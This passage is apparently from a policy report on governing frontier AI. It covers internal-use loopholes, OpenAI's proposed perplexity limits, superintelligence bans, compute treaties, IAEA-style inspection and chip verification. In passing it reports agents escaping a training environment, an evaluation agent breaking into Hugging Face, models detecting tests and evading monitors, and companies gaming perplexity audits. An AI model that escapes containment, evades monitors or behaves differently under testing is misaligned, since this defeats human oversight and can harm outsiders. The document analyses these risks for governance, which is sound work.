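Many licensing proposals apply when a company offers a model to others. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The U.S. Senate text defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a model to run its own research for a year without deploying it.

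Internal use could become the largest gap in a release licence. A refusal stops customers from using the model but leaves the company free to use it, perhaps to build a stronger successor. The company then keeps an advantage that nobody outside can see. In the interviews described earlier, many researchers expected companies to keep such models to themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI evaluation also showed that a model can harm outsiders before it goes on sale.

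The July text of the FRONTIER Act deals with internal use only indirectly. It defines deployment as giving a model to third parties, but requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. How the European rules apply to internal use is also uncertain, because they exempt research and testing before a model reaches the market. The SAFE AI Act is much clearer, since evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. It could also require companies to keep a set level of human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

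Even so, a single test before internal use would be hard to apply because a model changes throughout training and engineers try out unfinished versions every day. If each version needed approval, work would almost stop, but if only the final one did, staff could do most of the risky work with the version before it. Embedded evaluators are better suited to this because they can watch how staff use the unfinished versions and raise an alarm when something changes. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. A law would have to let them report directly to the regulator and bar the company from removing them for doing so.

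## Agreed limits on capability and bans on superintelligence

A licensing agency judges one model at a time and may approve a stronger one the following month, whereas an agreed limit applies to every developer at once and holds until the people who set it agree to change it. If Anthropic could show that its next model was safe, a licensing agency would approve it, but under a limit the company would still have to wait, so a limit would stop some harmless models. But each developer would also know where its rivals will stop, so two laboratories that both want six more months of testing could take that time without fear of falling behind.

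In early October 2026, several speakers at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders, suggested limiting how intelligent future systems may become. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported that a strict limit would amount to a ban on superhuman AI. He added that nobody can yet enforce such a limit, that no single laboratory or country could impose it, and that the US government actively opposed it.

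### OpenAI's moving limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman, now OpenAI's president, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, and developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same.

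Most safety proposals focus on whether an AI does what people intend. The first principle adds a concern that would remain even if it did. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", however well its designers have aligned it. Similarly, a client who cannot follow any of his honest lawyer's reasoning may get good results, but he signs whatever the lawyer puts in front of him.

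*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold in OpenAI's proposal would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal gives no number for this threshold, names nobody to check compliance, sets no penalty and has no legal force. It leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* describes a similar earlier statement, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted special oversight for systems above a high level of capability, within limits that the public would set democratically.

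Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the new proposal as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". It is true that no limits currently bind OpenAI. But according to Constantin, the company says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a training environment, and that the pause set it back against competitors. If so, OpenAI has been willing to give up some of its lead at least once, but it chose when to stop and resume, and a shared limit would take that choice away.

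### Perplexity as a yardstick

Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had suggested a way to measure where a limit should fall. A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how unsure the model is, on average, about the next token in text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

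OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, so perfect prediction would score 0. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. More recent models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's score is equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.7 would be equivalent to a choice between two.

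The differences look small, but Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8. He expects more to appear between about 0.7 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as models approach that range, partly because models will more often detect that they are being tested.

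He therefore proposes that developers commit to staying below a first common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

There may be little time to negotiate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models. This measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki mentions one model at about 0.76. Getting from there to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. But the new rate is based on less than a year of models, and OpenAI tested them on a small sample of its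 own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is partly an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute, which becomes a less useful legal threshold as algorithms improve. If somebody finds a way to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a limit at 0.70 still applies.

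### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to any particular danger, and ignore progress made after the first stage of training, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

The comparison problem looks solvable. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 80. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 120, the first model scores 0.80 per token, while the second scores 0.67 and appears to have gone beyond Pachocki's danger range. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. Measuring log-loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this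 difference.

Progress after the first stage is a more serious gap. In that first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for solving problems and behaving well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity doesn't register the second stage at all. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal version of an index that Epoch AI publishes:

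| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan thinks a low perplexity shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but that a model with a high perplexity may still be capable too. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved enormously.

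Limiting only pretraining could increase the danger, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that stage is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

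Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick immediately, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It would sometimes be unclear whether a company was cheating. For example, it might have good technical reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, which would change what their scores mean.

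Larsen and colleagues also worry that, under the limit, researchers would keep finding better methods that their companies could not yet use at full scale. If somebody stole those methods, or the companies dropped the limit, capabilities could jump. Nearly every way of slowing AI has this drawback, and the delay may still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues would support even the simple version of Pachocki's plan if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

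Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would measure a model's ability once training is complete, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Because low perplexity reliably indicates a capable model, it makes sense to use it as one trigger among several and require a model to stay under all of them. That closes most of the gap Kaplan describes. It doesn't answer Zach Stein-Perlman's comment under Davidmanheim's post that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A limit that waits for such evidence could last much longer than OpenAI expects.

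### Prohibiting superintelligence

Other proposals start with a ban and set the conditions, if any, for lifting it. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the first to sign.

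The second condition gives the public something close to a veto, which OpenAI's plan does not. But the statement is only a couple of lines long and leaves open how to establish public support. A poll of Americans, a vote in the United Nations and a series of national referendums could produce different results.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with no such conditions, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, published on 23 September. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but no scientific discovery would end it automatically. As an American law, it would also do little to prevent development in other countries, such as China.

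A ban on superintelligence is hard to apply because developers need to know whether a training run is legal before they start it, and nobody can say in advance whether a run will produce superintelligence. Testing the finished model is too late, because by then the superintelligence would already exist. Treaty drafters therefore usually ban something they can measure beforehand, most often training compute.

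The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would regulate fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, instead of compute or superintelligence. He considers it a more important and more manageable target. An inspector could check whether people still make the main decisions in a laboratory. But the rule would need to define how much human involvement is enough, or a company could comply by having someone approve the AI's decisions without reviewing them.

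Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, has argued for prohibition in an essay in the online magazine *Persuasion*, which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama promoted. He had earlier drafted a treaty with Akash Wasil that would cap training compute worldwide. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the cap would start at 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the trigger in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap.

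The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, published a more detailed draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and limited further training of existing models to 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing models. The ban would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

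MIRI's draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, without the ban, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the cap in about two and a half years. But the same research makes AI cheaper for hospitals and schools, so the ban would also block a good deal of useful work. MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

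### A treaty that pauses only on evidence

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals like these and recommended a conditional treaty instead. It would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and how the developer manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

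A ban stops developers until somebody shows that continuing is safe, whereas the conditional treaty lets them continue until somebody shows that it is dangerous. The two therefore differ most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are at present. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's result, and testers can't foresee every situation in which the model might do harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

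Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails tests of hard biology questions is unlikely to help a terrorist make a weapon, but one that passes might still be useless to a beginner in a laboratory. He suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether access to the model helps non-experts get further towards making a biological weapon.

Such a trial could take months, and under the conditional treaty work on the model would probably continue in the meantime, because nobody would yet have shown that the model was dangerous. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to supply positive evidence of safety. Their rule is safer for the most capable models, particularly now that many of them can detect when they are being tested. However, the conditional treaty requires much less of governments. A government that thinks the risk of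 extinction is exaggerated could still sign it, because if that government is right, the treaty will require little more than the audits.

Some plans combine a cap on training with a joint international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only the laboratory to train models using more than 10²³ operations, and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from using more than 2.5 × 10²⁵.

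| Proposal | What it measures | Whom it binds | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | Laboratories that agree | Better monitoring and proven safeguards |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nothing specified | Everyone, in principle | Scientific agreement and public support |
| Sanders's bill | Superintelligence | Developers under American law | Only a new law |
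| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Compute, above 10²¹ operations | Member states | A decision at the yearly review |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Compute, above 10²⁴ operations, and types of research | Member states, led by the US and China | Development without catastrophic risk |
| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Compute, then audit results | Member states | Nothing to lift unless auditors order a pause |

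Under OpenAI's plan, the companies that want to train the next model might also decide whether the milestone has been reached. Even an honest company would find it hard to judge this impartially while a competitor waited to start. An outside adjudicator, which Larsen and colleagues ask for, would improve the plan more than a better measure of the milestone would.

### Whom a limit would bind

The main objection to a ban is that if careful developers obey it and careless ones don't, the careless ones will eventually take the lead. The best Chinese open model trails by only about three months, so if the United States alone imposed a ban, a foreign developer might soon catch up, unless Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation. Altman and Brockman use the same reasoning to argue for shared rules, so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

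Supporters reply that very few organisations can train a frontier model. The United States has roughly five frontier laboratories, and China has several developers not far behind. All need large numbers of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes big training runs easier to detect than most banned activities. An agreement between the United States and China, backed by the other chip-making countries, could therefore cover nearly every organisation able to train such a model.

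This reply is strong only if the limit is high. Few organisations can train with 10²⁶ operations, but a great many could manage 10²¹, including university groups with no interest in superintelligence. However, a high limit becomes ineffective sooner as algorithms improve. Governments that want a lasting ban must either keep lowering the limit, which means monitoring more and more people, or restrict research, as MIRI proposes. The small number of frontier developers suggests that a pause of a few years is feasible, but it is much weaker evidence that a permanent ban is.

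A ban also increases the reward for cheating. If every other developer has stopped, a secret military project that continues for one more year could gain a lead it would not have had in an open race. The American consultants of 1946 saw the same danger in a promise not to build atomic bombs. Before signing, states will therefore want to know how reliably inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

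Companies could agree on a limit among themselves much faster than states could negotiate a treaty. But competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting their products, and Newton suggests that an explicit waiver for cooperation on safety might be useful. Such a waiver could also help the leading companies strengthen their position. The accord that AI executives signed with President Trump a few days before the Berkeley conference is only "morally binding", so a company that broke it would risk little more than embarrassment.

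## International inspection and certification

Governments that accept a limit on AI will want to know whether other governments are keeping to it. Most proposals for checking compliance borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. Unlike the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946, the IAEA inspects plants that states own and run themselves. This is close to the arrangement that the American consultants of 1946 had given up on.

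### How nuclear inspection works

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA check. They begin by declaring their nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the inventory each facility must submit, which lists the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material and any changes since the last report.

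The agency then checks whether the amount of material matches the records. Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 100 and ships 120. It should now hold 480. If the agency measures 478, it has to decide whether imprecise measurements explain the missing two kilograms or whether somebody took them. It counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so four gaps of this size would add up to enough for a bomb.

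Inspectors visit to weigh and sample the material themselves, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The agency also looks for activities that a state has not declared. A database collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts assigned to particular countries check the entries. About once a year, the agency compares all this information and draws a conclusion about each state. Krawec thinks the system works because the agency can check each source against the others.

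If a state can't explain a discrepancy, the case goes to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that supervise the agency between its annual conferences. The Board can declare that the state has broken its obligations and refer the case to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions later that year, but it was not required to, and any of its five permanent members could have vetoed them.

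The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection powers took forty years to build. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) notes that the agency adopted its first document on inspections in 1961, took a leading role against proliferation with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. The 1997 reform followed the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

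### Applying the same steps to AI

The best-known call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Under their proposal, any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies could start by voluntarily accepting some of these rules, which individual countries could then put into law.

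OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. That makes agreement easier, since governments disagree deeply about speech. This narrow focus also suited OpenAI, because everything it was selling in 2023 would have fallen below the threshold for licences and audits.

Each step of nuclear inspection has a rough equivalent for AI:

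| Step | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States list their material and plants | Companies or states register advanced chips, large data centres and planned training runs |
| Accounting | The agency compares stocks with shipments | The agency compares chips sold with chips installed, and computing capacity with declared runs |
| Inspection | Inspectors weigh, sample and seal | Inspectors check racks of chips and any monitoring devices |
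| Judgement | The Board of Governors | A board of member states |
| Consequence | Referral to the Security Council | Referral, or loss of chips or markets |

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 chips, but the manufacturers' records show that it bought 104,000. The company has to account for the other 4,000, which may be broken, resold or running somewhere else. Inspectors can test the declaration by looking for a random sample of the listed chips instead of counting every one. If 2 percent of the listed chips were missing, the chance of finding all the chips in a sample of 200 would be 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2 percent.

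The supply chain makes this kind of accounting easier for chips than for nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each product on the main nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip. A basic registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip maker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

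How widely an international inspection agency spread control over AI would depend on who sat on its governing board. Maas and Villalobos describe a design by Gutierrez in which a forum of member states decides by supermajority and technical staff can issue alerts about dangerous systems. Developers and states could contest an alert before an arbitration board. This design would give small countries a vote they don't have today, though ordinary people would still depend on their governments to use it well. The question is still hypothetical, because no international body has the power to inspect an AI developer.

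### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear material accounting works because a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places. If a thief copies a model's weights, the original file stays where it was, so the inventory still balances. An agency can therefore keep track of chips and training runs, but it can't track models in the same way.

The second difficulty is that training a model of a given ability takes less and less hardware. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100 days on about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With cooling, the chips would draw nearly 30 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, after two years about 800 chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time, using less than one megawatt.

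Belfield's proposals assume that progress will continue to come mainly from more computing power. He says the case for them would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, which they since have. But the companies with the most chips will probably still be the first to develop new abilities. Inspecting large data centres could therefore give governments some control over the first model with a dangerous ability, but much less over the copies and cheaper imitations that follow.

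Civilian and military uses also overlap more in AI than in nuclear technology. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and a bomb usually needs about 90 percent, so an inspector can learn a lot from a sample. The same AI model might find flaws in a hospital's software and in an enemy's power grid, so an inspector can't determine how an army will use it, even with complete knowledge of how a company trained it.

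Nuclear inspection also differs politically from what AI would need. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspection only of states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open some civilian sites voluntarily. In AI, the United States and China most need inspecting, and both could veto any Security Council penalty. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side inspected the other, are a closer precedent. Belfield briefly suggests such a treaty for AI as a further option.

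Hatz found that critics of the nuclear analogy also point to the large role of private companies, disagreement about the risks, and the speed and uncertainty of AI development. The last point is serious because an agency that took forty years to acquire its powers would be far too late. Maas and Villalobos report that Drexel and Depp think states would find such intense oversight nearly impossible to negotiate, and that Howard fears central control would entrench today's leading laboratories.

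Belfield answers three common objections. The first is that governments don't agree about the danger. He replies that leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce better evidence. The second is that AI is intangible software, and he responds that training it requires huge and expensive facilities. Third, he considers the IAEA a success, with 178 member states and inspection standards that most of them respect. His second answer is the best, but it gets weaker as training needs less hardware. The first is too optimistic, because two governments can agree that AI is dangerous and still refuse to admit each other's inspectors.

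Inspectorates can also detect a violation without stopping it. Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Lawfare, 2024) illustrates the limits of the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart with the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

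Doing without inspectors has been worse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the Soviet Union, despite the treaty, kept a weapons programme secret until defectors revealed it. According to Belfield, governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but American drug companies lobbied against the change to protect their trade secrets. AI companies would have the same reason to oppose inspections.

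Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the comparison fails, because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. On that view, designers of AI inspections should keep the IAEA's practice of checking several independent sources against each other but look elsewhere for a model of penalties.

### Other kinds of institution

An inspectorate is one of several international bodies that governments could create. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes four. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and help states apply them, and it might also monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced models, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make AI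 more reliable. Several of the people who wrote the paper worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, which include all four of these:

| Model | Existing example | Proposal for AI | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | The UN's climate science panel | Commission on Frontier AI | Too little settled science, and political pressure |
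| Political agreement | G7 and OECD | A coalition of democracies on new technology | No force unless binding |
| Coordinated regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards fall behind the technology |
| Enforcement | IAEA | OpenAI's proposed agency | Hard to negotiate and slow to build |
| Emergency response | Financial Stability Board | A board to keep AI from destabilising world politics | May act too late |
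| Joint research | CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva | AI Safety Project | Draws safety researchers away from laboratories |
| Shared benefits | Gavi, which funds vaccination | Frontier AI Collaborative | May spread dangerous technology |

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues are cautious about all four of their proposals. They think a scientific commission is worthwhile in most circumstances, but that smaller and quicker expert panels may do better while there is so little science to draw on. The governance organisation could be valuable if the dangers are global and technical defences are inadequate, though its value depends heavily on which states join. They doubt that the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other forms of aid, because a lack of education and infrastructure is often a bigger obstacle than a lack of access to a model. The Safety Project could struggle to get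 access to the models it needs to study, since laboratories fear leaks.

They also describe a scale of monitoring. At the mild end, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In the middle, an international body checks that each country has adopted and is enforcing suitable rules. At the intrusive end, inspectors enter data centres. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

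### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies to their national regulators. A country would qualify if its laws and its regulator met an agreed minimum standard. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The model comes partly from aviation, where states can keep out flights from countries that don't meet international standards.

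Suppose country A sells $30 billion of AI products abroad each year, and meeting the standard would cost its industry $4 billion a year. If members buy only a tenth of those exports, staying out costs A $3 billion a year, so it stays out. If they buy half, staying out costs $15 billion and A does better to join. Joining becomes cheaper once members buy a little over 13 percent of A's exports (4 divided by 30). Each country that joins raises the cost of staying out for the rest, so a few large importers could lead others to join.

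Members must also resist making exceptions. Suppose Country B, a member, could save $1 billion a year by buying cheaper products from an uncertified country. Most sanctions are weakened for this reason. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If B sells $20 billion of AI products to other members, it would then risk $20 billion in sales to save $1 billion. Members would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rule, which reverses the usual problem of getting states to enforce one together.

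The incentive to join is weakest for the countries whose membership matters most. A third country with a huge home market and only $3 billion of AI exports would not pay $4 billion to join even if every other country were a member. The threat to withhold chips wouldn't persuade it either if it made its own. A government that expects superintelligence to bring military dominance won't be deterred by losing a few billion dollars of trade. Importing countries might also hesitate to exclude the United States because they depend on its models.

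Customs officers would also have trouble enforcing the import rule, because they can't tell from inspecting a shipment of cars whether an uncertified model designed the brakes. Software is even harder to check. Cursor, for example, included a Chinese model without announcing it. The rule would be more practical if it covered only AI models and services, not ordinary goods.

The plan's main attraction is that foreign inspectors would rarely need to enter a laboratory. National regulators would deal with the companies, which reduces the risk of inspectors stealing trade secrets. The organisation could monitor companies directly for governments that lacked the staff and asked for help. But everyone has to trust each country's regulator. The plan also excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect agreement on military AI to come more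 slowly and hope that civilian rules will serve as a trial. Until there is such an agreement, a government could keep its certificate even if it moved its most dangerous project into the defence ministry.

### Using chips as leverage

Belfield sets out four institutions that would support one another. He gives the advantages and drawbacks of each and doesn't rank them.

Belfield's first proposal is national regulation, in which a developer tells its government before a large training run and might eventually need its approval. He thinks the burden would be small, because only a few companies carry out such runs, once or twice a year. His second is an International AI Agency to harmonise national rules, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. He would like every leading state to belong, but thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. Such an agency could reassure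 the allies about each other but give them no information about China, the rival they worry about most.

The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would penalise countries that break the rules. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries and divide the world into members and outsiders, and that it could antagonise China. But he points out that American export controls already do much of this, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access.

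The fourth is a joint project led by the United States with allies and companies. Belfield compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. In his judgement, it ranks first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security, and last on feasibility.

Of the four, the chips agreement adds most to the IAEA model, because members could penalize violations by withholding chips, without going through the Security Council. But only countries that control the supply of chips could impose that penalty, so the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would hold most of the power. A country such as Kenya would have to comply with standards it had little part in writing.

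### What inspectors could check now

The ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* fall into three groups. Methods in the first, such as satellite images and intelligence, need little or no help from the suspected state. Those in the second need the state's permission, and those in the third need rules about the chips themselves. These groups are listed roughly in order of readiness.

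Governments can already look for very large data centres from outside. Belfield estimated that the biggest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Of the three nuclear tools that Krawec examines in detail, she rates a public database of AI developments as the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting by companies comes next, since they already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks. She rates hardware inventories low because, although companies could easily draw them up, no authority can yet compel them to.

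Remote checks on chips need more work. One would confirm a chip's location using the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. If the reply comes back within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server, because light can travel only 600 kilometres, there and back, in that time. In another check, an auditor sends questions to randomly chosen chips that a company has declared idle. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns that the chip is busy without seeing what it is computing.

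The most powerful methods would take years to introduce, because engineers would have to build them into new chips and older chips would stay in use. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop without regular permission from an outside authority, and others that start a large run only after several parties have approved it. The second kind would come closest to full collective control, since each party would hold a veto. With either kind, whoever stole or abused the codes might be able to shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its laboratories.

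*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, assesses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Those assumptions are sensible because governments will need verification most when relations are bad. A state could try to get round any single method, so a serious agreement would combine several. Protecting privacy matters as much as detecting violations. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American help with other countries' nuclear safety. It found that cooperation on complex technology requires a great deal of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

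Checking that a model is safe is much further off than checking how large its training run was. The 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) explains that an ideal agreement might let a developer proceed only after an international body had approved its evidence of safety. Because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for that, the paper uses limits on training compute as a substitute. Inspectors could therefore confirm that everyone had kept to the compute limit even if it no longer separated dangerous models from harmless ones.

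Inspections could also be too slow. In nuclear inspection, breakout time is the period between a state's decision to break the rules and its having enough material for a bomb. It usually gives other governments weeks or months to respond. Brundage warns in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that some dangerous changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though others could take months and nobody yet knows which. He suggests that AI systems might act as auditors and watch for these changes, since people could not react in time. Each government would then need to trust that the auditor was not working for the other side, and would probably want to examine its weights and training before letting it into a data centre.

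## Summits, declarations and United Nations bodies

No government has yet agreed to let international inspectors into its AI data centres. Diplomacy over frontier AI has mostly produced declarations, scientific reports and promises of further talks, which no court can enforce. These can still help governments agree on what the dangers are, so that their negotiators can focus on remedies. Declarations can also establish norms, such as publishing safety tests, and settle definitions that a later treaty can reuse.

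The most immediate use is probably in handling incidents. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack. With an agreed channel, American officials could tell them within the hour what had happened and which machines to disconnect, without either government having to accept any limit on its models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked the Security Council on 23 September for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman made a similar request. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

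### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote that August, created two bodies. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They summarise existing research once a year and can publish shorter briefs in between. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and leave out military AI. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and researchers.

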